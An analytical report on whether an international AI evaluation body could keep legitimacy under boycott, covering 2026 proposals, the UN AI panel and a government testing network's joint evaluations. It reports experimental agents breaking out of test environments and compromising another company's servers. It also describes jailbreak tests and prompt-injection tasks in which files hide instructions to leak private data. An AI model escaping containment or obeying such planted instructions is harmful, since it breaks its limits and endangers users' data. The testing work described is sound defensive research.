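# Legitimacy of an international AI evaluation body when rival blocs refuse to recognise it

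## What an international AI evaluation body would do and what recognition means

An international AI evaluation body would test AI models for dangerous capabilities and other risks on behalf of many states, and report the results. It would not need the power to ban a model or fine its developer. No such body exists as of December 2026, but during the autumn several governments, several hundred scientists and the UN Secretary-General each proposed parts of one. They mostly had in mind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The United States and China, which lead the development of those models, did not sign the governments' main declaration. This raises the question of what would happen to such a body if a major power, or a bloc of states around it, refused to deal with it because of who sat on it or because they thought it biased.

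### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, in the week when national leaders spoke at the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to test models before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers action.

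Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch. Twenty-one were from 20 countries, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and the other was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The Call is not binding and, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, it establishes no agency, specifies no thresholds and requires no testing.

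Stubb would prefer a new institution inside the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), which relays an interview with Politico, reports that he left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN, and that he hopes both Washington and Beijing will eventually join. The sponsors were thus already giving up detail to gain broader support.

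The United States responded within two days. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the country would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said that rapid progress was no reason to restrict the technology through new global governance structures. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which retells a Wall Street Journal account of the diplomacy, adds that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards are mostly consumers of AI and do not host the leading companies.

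The scientists' open letter of 13 October had a narrower purpose. Its 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were responding to a series of security failures. In the most serious, in July, more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and compromised servers at the company Hugging Face. The letter, which dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes at length, urges organisations to keep models with strong hacking abilities off outside networks by default. It also proposes an international body to standardise safer ways of connecting them and to keep a record of containment failures, which would eventually become public. It does not propose that the body test models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international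 body to oversee advanced AI* reports his argument that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

In an address to an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. Speaking to journalists at the close of the summit that day, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The weaker request may prove more realistic, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The framework would include coordinated approaches to testing and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The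 summit aimed for common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* describes, rather than a treaty.

France, which was not on the Finnish-Norwegian list, had meanwhile produced its own text, the Paris Call. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with France on 9 November. Under the Call, governments and companies are to work towards a common framework for assessing risks and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, although the United States was not among the first signatories.

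None of these texts describes an international laboratory that would itself run tests on models. The Finnish-Norwegian Call comes nearest, but "enable verification" could mean running tests, checking tests that others have run, or keeping a list of approved testers. Guterres wants independent evaluation but has not said who should do it. An international evaluation body is therefore an extrapolation from the proposals. States would probably have to build one, in some form, if they took the language about independent evaluation seriously and did not want to leave the work to national institutes.

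Some critics think governments should not wait for a worldwide agreement. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating one would take years while the companies carried on. He thinks the European Union and the United States could already hold developers to account by enforcing their existing laws. His point about timing has force, but his alternative offers less to countries that have neither the leading companies nor a market large enough to discipline them.

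### How an evaluation works

An evaluator first needs access to the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an evaluator with enough computing power can test it without permission. For a closed model, the evaluator depends on the developer, who may offer the ordinary public product, a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, or a view of the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The kind of access limits what a test can find. If a model declines to plan an attack on a computer network, it may lack the ability, or its training may only have taught it to refuse, and a tester with only the public product cannot easily tell which. If the evaluator can test a model before its release, known as pre-release access, the developer can fix faults before the public is exposed to them.

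Someone then has to decide what to test for and what would count as a worrying result. The designers have to turn a fear such as "criminals could use this model to attack a power company" into a set of tasks. For example, they might build forty practice networks, each with a planted weakness, and record how long human specialists take to break in. They normally keep at least some of the tasks secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. The choice of subject is partly political. The Paris Call's evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Vukosi Marivate, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, has by contrast pointed out that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A body that tested only in English would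 miss these differences between languages.

Whoever runs the test must also choose which tools the model may use, how much computing power it gets and how many attempts it is allowed, and these choices can change the result a great deal. Suppose two laboratories test the same model and report their results honestly. The model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into any given practice network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the first laboratory allows one attempt per network, it will report a success rate of about 10 per cent. If the second allows ten attempts and counts a network as breached if any of them succeeds, it will report about 65 per cent, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

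The tests can also do harm, as the July incident showed. The scientists demanded strong containment from organisations that test models as well as from those that build them, so an international body would have to meet the same standard.

Evaluators still have to judge what a score implies about risk. Practice networks are simpler than a power company's, and real defenders react. A low score means only that one tester, with a particular set of tools and budget, did not get the model to do the task. A better-equipped tester might. Findings that a model can do something dangerous are therefore more reliable than findings that it cannot, and a cautious evaluator words the two differently.

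The last step is publication. The evaluator may release everything, release only a summary, or report in confidence to governments and the developer. Full release lets outsiders check the work, but it can also give attackers instructions, expose trade secrets and make the secret tasks unusable in later tests. The Paris Call's formula of publishing non-sensitive results does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and a state that distrusts the evaluator will want a say in that decision.

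### What a state can grant or refuse

Recognition here means a state's acceptance of the body. It has four parts, which a government can give or withhold separately. A state can become a member and take part in governing the body. It can contribute money. It can allow access by letting companies under its jurisdiction hand over their models. It can accept the results by letting its regulators, courts or public buyers rely on them. A boycott is a deliberate refusal of one or more of these.

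Suppose the government of a country with two large AI companies declines to join the evaluation body because a rival power has a seat on the board. It contributes nothing to the budget, but it lets its companies submit models before release because foreign banks will not buy untested ones. When the body reports that one of these models can write working attack code, the foreign ministry denounces the report and the national regulator privately tells the company to fix the problem. The government has refused membership and funding but granted access, and it acts on the body's findings despite publicly rejecting them.

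Governments already behave in such divided ways. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing organisation, early access to their models until 11 October 2026. In CNA's account, the dispute concerned only early access. States can also contribute people to an exercise without endorsing its conclusions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists China among the more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated members of an expert advisory panel, and states that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy.

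Different actors control the four parts, and this affects what a boycott can do. Governments decide on membership and public money. Developers primarily control access to their closed models, though a government can forbid it. Nobody can refuse access to an open-weight model once its parameters are online. Many regulators, insurers and customers decide whether to accept results, and they need not follow their foreign ministry. The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call could supply a body with members, funds and a readiness to use its findings, but most of them could not supply the models, over which Washington and Beijing have far more control.

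Emmanuel Macron argued at Bridgetown that access to markets should be conditional on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call. If enough large markets adopted this idea, a developer would have a commercial reason to submit to evaluation, whatever its government thought. That government could still forbid it, and might treat the condition as a trade barrier.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

A boycott withdraws cooperation, and it usually comes with a claim that the body has no right to the role it has taken. An institution has sociological legitimacy if people believe it has the right to do its work, which a researcher could establish with surveys and by watching what governments do. It has normative legitimacy if it does have that right, judged by moral or political standards that one can state and defend. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. After a hostile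 campaign, half the world may stop believing that a scrupulous body has a right to its role, and people may go on believing that a captured body does out of habit or because of good publicity.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane address the normative question by looking for conditions on which people who disagree about justice could still agree to support an institution. Their standard is stricter than state consent but less strict than full global democracy. They argue that state consent is not enough because many governments do not represent their people, so their consent carries little moral weight, and because weak states often consent for lack of a real alternative. They also reject full global democracy as a requirement, since no existing institution could meet it.

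Three of Buchanan and Keohane's conditions concern what the institution does. Minimal moral acceptability means that it does not persist in serious injustice and, above all, that it respects the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not get without it. If a feasible alternative would do markedly better, its claim to support weakens. Institutional integrity means that it does not depart grossly from its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane treat these conditions as matters of degree, so an institution's claim grows stronger the more fully it meets them. They also require accountability and transparency, because outsiders cannot judge any of this without reliable information and some way of imposing consequences. Besides being disclosed, the information must reach people who can use it, and critics must be able to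 challenge the terms on which the institution is held accountable.

An AI evaluation body would probably meet the moral minimum easily. Comparative benefit would be harder to show, because some states already have their own testing institutes. The best argument for a shared body is that it would help states that lack this capacity. At Bridgetown, UN official Amandeep Singh Gill gave a rough measure of the inequality. Mediafax reports his figures as about 500 AI incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

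Integrity could fail without anyone acting in bad faith. If one bloc's companies published their models' parameters and the other's did not, a body that had promised equal treatment would find many faults in the first bloc's models and few in the second's, simply because it could examine the first more closely. Transparency is also a problem because some tasks and results have to stay secret, so an outsider whom both sides trust would have to see them.

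Buchanan and Keohane also say that a legitimate global institution should presumptively have the continuing consent of democratic states, which is awkward for a body caught between blocs. Read strictly, this gives an American refusal more moral weight than a Chinese one, and a Chinese diplomat could fairly reply that the standard favours one side. The difficulty is smaller for a body that only reports. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that issue rules and reward compliance or penalise non-compliance, whereas an evaluator that publishes findings claims a more modest right. It would move closer to ruling, and need a stronger justification, if governments adopted Macron's suggestion and made access to their markets depend on its findings.

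### Three different complaints

Legitimacy in this sense has little bearing on whether anyone should believe a particular test result. A distinction drawn by David Cash and colleagues is more useful for that question. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) examines why some scientific assessments influence decisions and others do not, and finds that users judge an assessment on three counts. Credibility is the scientific adequacy of its evidence and argument. Salience is its relevance to the decisions users face. Legitimacy, as the paper uses the term, is the perception that the assessment's producers were unbiased, respected the differing values of the people concerned and treated opposing interests fairly. This is narrower than Buchanan and Keohane's notion of legitimacy and closer to the ordinary idea of fairness. The paper also warns that efforts to improve one of the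 three often weaken the others. Giving every bloc a seat may make an evaluation body look fairer but also delay its reports until the models they cover are no longer in use.

These two sets of ideas help separate objections that governments tend to combine. The objection that an evaluation body has no right to test AI systems concerns its authority. Trump and Kratsios came close to making this objection in September, when they rejected global control of AI before anyone had proposed a board, a budget or a method. Better science or a fairer distribution of seats would not address their objection. A narrower mandate, meaning the legal or political decision that says what a body may do, might address it, or some benefit large enough to persuade the US government to reconsider.

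A government that calls the body biased accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that somebody may test AI systems, but disputes whether this body does it fairly. It may object to who sits on the board, the expert panels and the staff, who chose them, which subjects the body chooses, or whether rival companies face the same tests. The body can respond by changing its appointments and procedures. For instance, members of the UN's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, which the UN presents as a safeguard of impartiality, though such a rule may not persuade a hostile government.

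"You are wrong" is the easiest of these to settle, at least in principle, because another laboratory can repeat the test. The two laboratories in the example above would find within an afternoon that they had allowed different numbers of attempts. The comparable assessments and common terminology that Guterres requested at Bridgetown (WAM 2026) would make such differences quicker to find, but they would not settle the objection of a state that denied the body's right to test.

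A government may voice one complaint and mean another, and asking what would satisfy it can help show which one it means. If it would accept the result after a laboratory of its own choosing repeated the test, the complaint was about accuracy. If it would object to any board that included its rival, the complaint was about membership. A government that dislikes a finding has good reason to attack the people who produced it, because a dispute over seats on the board can last for years, while a dispute over a score may end the first time a laboratory friendly to that government gets the same number.

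## The UN scientific panel on AI and the American vote against it

Since February 2026, a UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts has been summarising for governments what researchers know about AI. Its role is more modest than an evaluation body's would be, because it does not test models, but the United States still voted against appointing its members. This makes the panel an early case of an international AI body working without the approval of the leading AI power.

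### How the panel came about

UN member states promised to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. They also promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments discuss policy. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details. On 17 July 2025 their negotiators, Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish colleague, sent delegations a fourth revised draft under a silence procedure, meaning that the text would stand unless somebody objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The Trump administration, already in office, could have demanded a vote but did not.

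The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel the job of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may add shorter thematic briefs. Military AI is outside its remit. It has no laboratory, no access to closed models and no right to inspect a company. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* adds that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

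The Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 names to the Assembly. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

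The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. AP identifies the two Chinese members as Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Germany is the only other country with two members, so the 40 come from 37 countries. The limit on nationality holds the United States and China to a tenth of the seats between them, although by the estimates in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent.

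### The vote of 12 February 2026

When Guterres's list reached the Assembly, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Mexico and Uruguay said they regretted the request, with Uruguay speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China.

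Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But the panel cannot regulate anything, and the member states had agreed on its mandate by consensus less than six months earlier. Spain's delegate argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that call for governance no state can build alone.

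That defence may have confirmed the American suspicion. The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue, and in 2027 the chairs of the second Dialogue are to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. An American official could therefore accept that the panel has no power and still see it as the first stage of a process meant to produce rules.

Lovelace's second complaint was that international bodies might come under the influence of authoritarian regimes seeking "controlled surveillance societies". Her government would not give such bodies authority over AI. This objection to the panel is fairly weak, because the panel has no such authority and members from China, Russia and Iran hold four of its 40 seats. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs it, later told the Assembly that no member can veto the majority's view. The rule that members serve as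 individuals offers weaker protection. A scientist who runs a state institute may still hesitate to contradict his government, and under the resolution the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments.

She also objected that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres pointed to the number of candidates and to their review by three bodies, which he called independent, but this does not explain how 2,600 names were narrowed to 40. All three bodies also belong to the UN system, so their involvement would do little to reassure a government that distrusts the UN. This was probably the easiest of the American complaints to remedy, since the UN could have published the reasons for its choices.

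It is hard to know whether any remedy would have changed the American vote. Lovelace objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that the United States might have accepted a different panel. But if it thinks AI is not a matter for the UN, no choice of 40 members would have satisfied it.

Ukraine's much narrower objection was to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine supported the panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it. But its delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that these might amount to a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting everyone else, and it abstained.

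The disclosure rules partly answer Ukraine's objection. The panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, said in June that members update their disclosures continually and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. But Ukraine cannot check declarations that the panel does not publish. Separate votes on each name would have let Ukraine oppose Neznamov alone, but they would also have encouraged every government to vote against scientists from countries it disliked. A panel chosen that way might have had no Russians, Israelis or Iranians, and perhaps no Americans.

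### What the American refusal cost

The American vote had little visible effect on the panel's work. Kumar and Palmer took their seats. The panel can read published research without American companies' permission, and its named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. American diplomats did not speak when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. She talked about AI adoption and economic growth.

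An evaluation body could not count on getting off so lightly, because it would need models that a hostile government can withhold.

The wider American position is that countries should cooperate on AI in groups of their own choosing. Lovelace promised support for "like-minded nations" working together, and in June the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach. China wants the UN to take the leading role. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on cooperation in AI with the support of 140 states, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ* (2026). At the June briefing China's delegate welcomed the panel, warned against an "AI Iron curtain" and asked for more help for developing countries.

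CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the United States and China clashed at the Security Council in September. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that Washington's opposition to global governance served attempts by certain major powers to keep their technological lead through monopoly.

China's support for the UN does not mean it would accept inspection. Beijing gives up nothing by backing a panel that examines no Chinese models, and its support pleases many developing countries. China is also setting up its own AI organisation, which 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish.

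### Independence from governments and from companies

The negotiators of 2025 had already disagreed about how close governments should be to the scientists. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Northern states fiercely opposed any channel that might let governments influence the panel.

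Each position had some merit. Most developing countries depend on AI systems that they did not build and cannot inspect, and a panel with no formal tie to them might easily take up the concerns of rich countries' laboratories instead. Northern states feared that governments given a say over procedure would soon want one over findings. The North largely got its way on this point, but the resolution does not explain how the panel's members should make decisions, review drafts or deal with disagreement, which left them to write their own rules. Oweke attributes these gaps to governments' failure to agree on anything more detailed.

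Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of the large technology companies. Yet Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. There is a practical reason to include them, since much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the firms that build them. The American government rejected a panel on which American industry is fairly well represented, with as many seats as China, Russia and Iran combined.

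The UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, involves governments very differently. Governments meet in a plenary that sets the panel's rules, and they help choose the questions and review the drafts. Scientists write the reports and remain responsible for the evidence, but governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. A full assessment cycle takes six or seven years.

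Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the result, because a government that has argued over every sentence of a summary and then accepted it will find it awkward to call the document foreign propaganda a month later. But the procedure also lets governments delay or water down findings they dislike, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised. Delay alone would make an AI report almost useless, since a report that took six years would describe models nobody uses any more. The AI panel avoids both problems because it doesn't ask governments to approve its reports, but this means that no government has ever approved any of its work, and Washington had no earlier approval to withdraw.

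The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) proposed that an advisory council review the panel's annual report and add footnotes. If governments sat on such a council, a dissenting government could record its objection in a footnote without changing the scientists' text. The resolution contains no such arrangement.

### The first report and its critics

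The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed it, and plans a fuller one for 2027. The members divided into seven working groups and met in person in Madrid in April. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. The report describes the institutions needed to assess AI independently as "embryonic" and finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models. An international evaluation body would fill this gap, but the panel does not propose one.

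At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked the co-chairs why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role, and that making them would politicise its work and damage its ability to present evidence. Ressa said that avoiding prescription made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The co-chairs were partly claiming merit for something they had to do, since their mandate forbids prescription. But Bengio added that people who had watched governments argue over the climate panel's summaries had advised him and his colleagues to keep facts separate from preferences, warning that mixing the two compromises the facts.

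Some governments found this separation hard to accept. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China, speaking for itself, hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. India wanted strict adherence to the agreed mandate and no policy prescription. If the panel had made such recommendations, it would have given some support to the American charge of overreach.

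A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown itself to be independent. They were not hostile to the project; one of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel. They stressed that they had no evidence that companies or states had captured the panel, but objected that outsiders could not rule it out. The panel's report named the donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and it contained no declarations of members' interests. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The panel's secretariat sits in the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote. According to Oweke, member states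 had been unwilling to put it there and had wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies.

Tucker and colleagues also questioned the contents. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its account of what AI can do. It gives more space to frontier models and catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and does not explain why. The critics observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The clearest example is Bengio, who also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which Ressa called an important source for the panel.

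The resolution gives governments no power to approve the panel's text, and the report states that the panel had full discretion over what went in, although Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the findings as they do the climate panel's. The critics have a stronger case about disagreement among the members. They accuse the report of smoothing over disputes that the panel's mandate requires it to document. Bengio had told the Assembly that any member could have recorded a dissent at the end of the report, and that nobody did. That is a safeguard, but only for disputes that survive the drafting. Ressa said that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", so readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Readers cannot tell which of the report's claims every member held from the start and which were compromises.

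The critics' remedies include publishing the panel's method and its members' interests, creating a standing committee that can exclude conflicted members from particular decisions, and pooling donations so that no single government pays for any piece of work. These would help with Ukraine's complaint and part of the American one. Governments friendly to the panel had been asking for something similar. In February, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on operating procedures and make them public. In June, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Britain was still asking whether they would publish their methodology.

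### A Russian resolution in support of the panel

In November Russia offered the panel support it may not have wanted. It submitted a draft resolution to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The title described the resolution as supporting the functioning of the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, India and China in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

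Reports differ on how many states abstained. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 states, in line with the 183 and 184 that took part in two other votes EconoTimes reports from the same meeting. With 42 abstentions, the total would be 178. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

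Many of the 57 had welcomed the panel in February. The European Union, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had all signed the statement welcoming its appointment, but now opposed a resolution that ostensibly supported it. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. None of these reported reasons concerned the panel's members or its science.

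Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western states were hiding behind pretexts because they disliked the passages on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. The draft does oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few companies and countries, an implicit criticism of the United States and its allies. Procedural objections alone probably do not explain the split, since Mexico also insisted that states respect the panel's existing mandate and still voted yes. Reluctance to give Moscow a diplomatic success may also have influenced the vote, but the tally does not show how much.

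In February the Assembly was appointing the panel's 40 members, while in November the committee was voting on a Russian text about them, so the fall from 117 votes to 79 does not show a collapse in support for the panel. That difference could be overlooked when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether to continue the panel. An opponent could then cite the 57 votes against a resolution of support, even though most of those who cast them did not object to the panel.

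The founders of an international body can make it harder for one bloc to speak in its name, even though the body cannot stop a government from adopting its cause. Costa Rica and Spain were joint negotiators of the 2025 resolution, and El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue. Each pair included a developing country and a developed one. If a similar pair had introduced the November text, European governments would at least have had to argue about its contents.

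## The ten-member evaluation network and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN panel reviews research but does not run tests. A ten-member network of government institutes, which includes the United States but not China, has tested AI models together since 2024. In July 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. No G7 country had joined at its launch, and its published functions do not include testing.

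### A testing network without China

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one from the European Union. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became coordinator. The announcement attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed that public trust would help countries adopt the technology.

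The United States has stayed in this network while rejecting the UN's work on AI. On 13 February 2026, the day after the United States voted against the UN panel's members, the US standards agency, NIST, announced the network's list of agreed practices. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States takes part to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese diplomat could quote that line as evidence that the network serves American policy. It would be weak evidence, since the other nine members have purposes of their own, but the line would still make the network an awkward starting point for a body that wanted Chinese recognition.

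### The joint tests of 2025

After a pilot in November 2024, the network published two larger joint tests in 2025. The first, in February, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes took about 700 prompts from three public datasets and translated all or some of them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore's institute, which led the exercise, ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. A third model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant, and people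 who spoke the language then assessed the answers themselves.

The human assessors found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Both models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

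The automated judge was unreliable in some languages, disagreeing with the human assessors in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice along with a warning about the law. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human assessor rejected it because the advice would help the user run the test anyway.

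Human assessors also have to decide whose law and customs apply. Canada's institute translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the legal and cultural setting of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. In that setting, some prompts meant to describe a misuse of AI no longer did. The network also ran tests in Mandarin without any institution from mainland China. If Beijing disagreed about what counts as an acceptable answer, repeating such a test would not settle its objection to the results.

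The second exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that the Singapore-led strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a false passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could leak sensitive information without anyone intending it, for example by posting a list of tweets that included a password.

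The larger of the two models, whose weights are private, passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks depending on the language, with an average of 46 per cent. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23 per cent. An agent could fail without behaving dangerously, either by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by being unable to operate the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. The samples were also small. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so modest differences between languages may be due to chance.

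*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the aim of the agent exercise as improving testing methods rather than ranking models. Both reports therefore conceal which model got which score, and the report on agents does not name its models. This made cooperation easier because no government had to defend a national company against its partners. But it also means the network has not yet faced the situation most likely to provoke a boycott, where an international group publishes a damaging finding about a named frontier model from a powerful country.

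### Who ran the models

The network's members had different roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published record of all three exercises to identify which institutes helped design the tests and which ran any models. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both of the 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the second.

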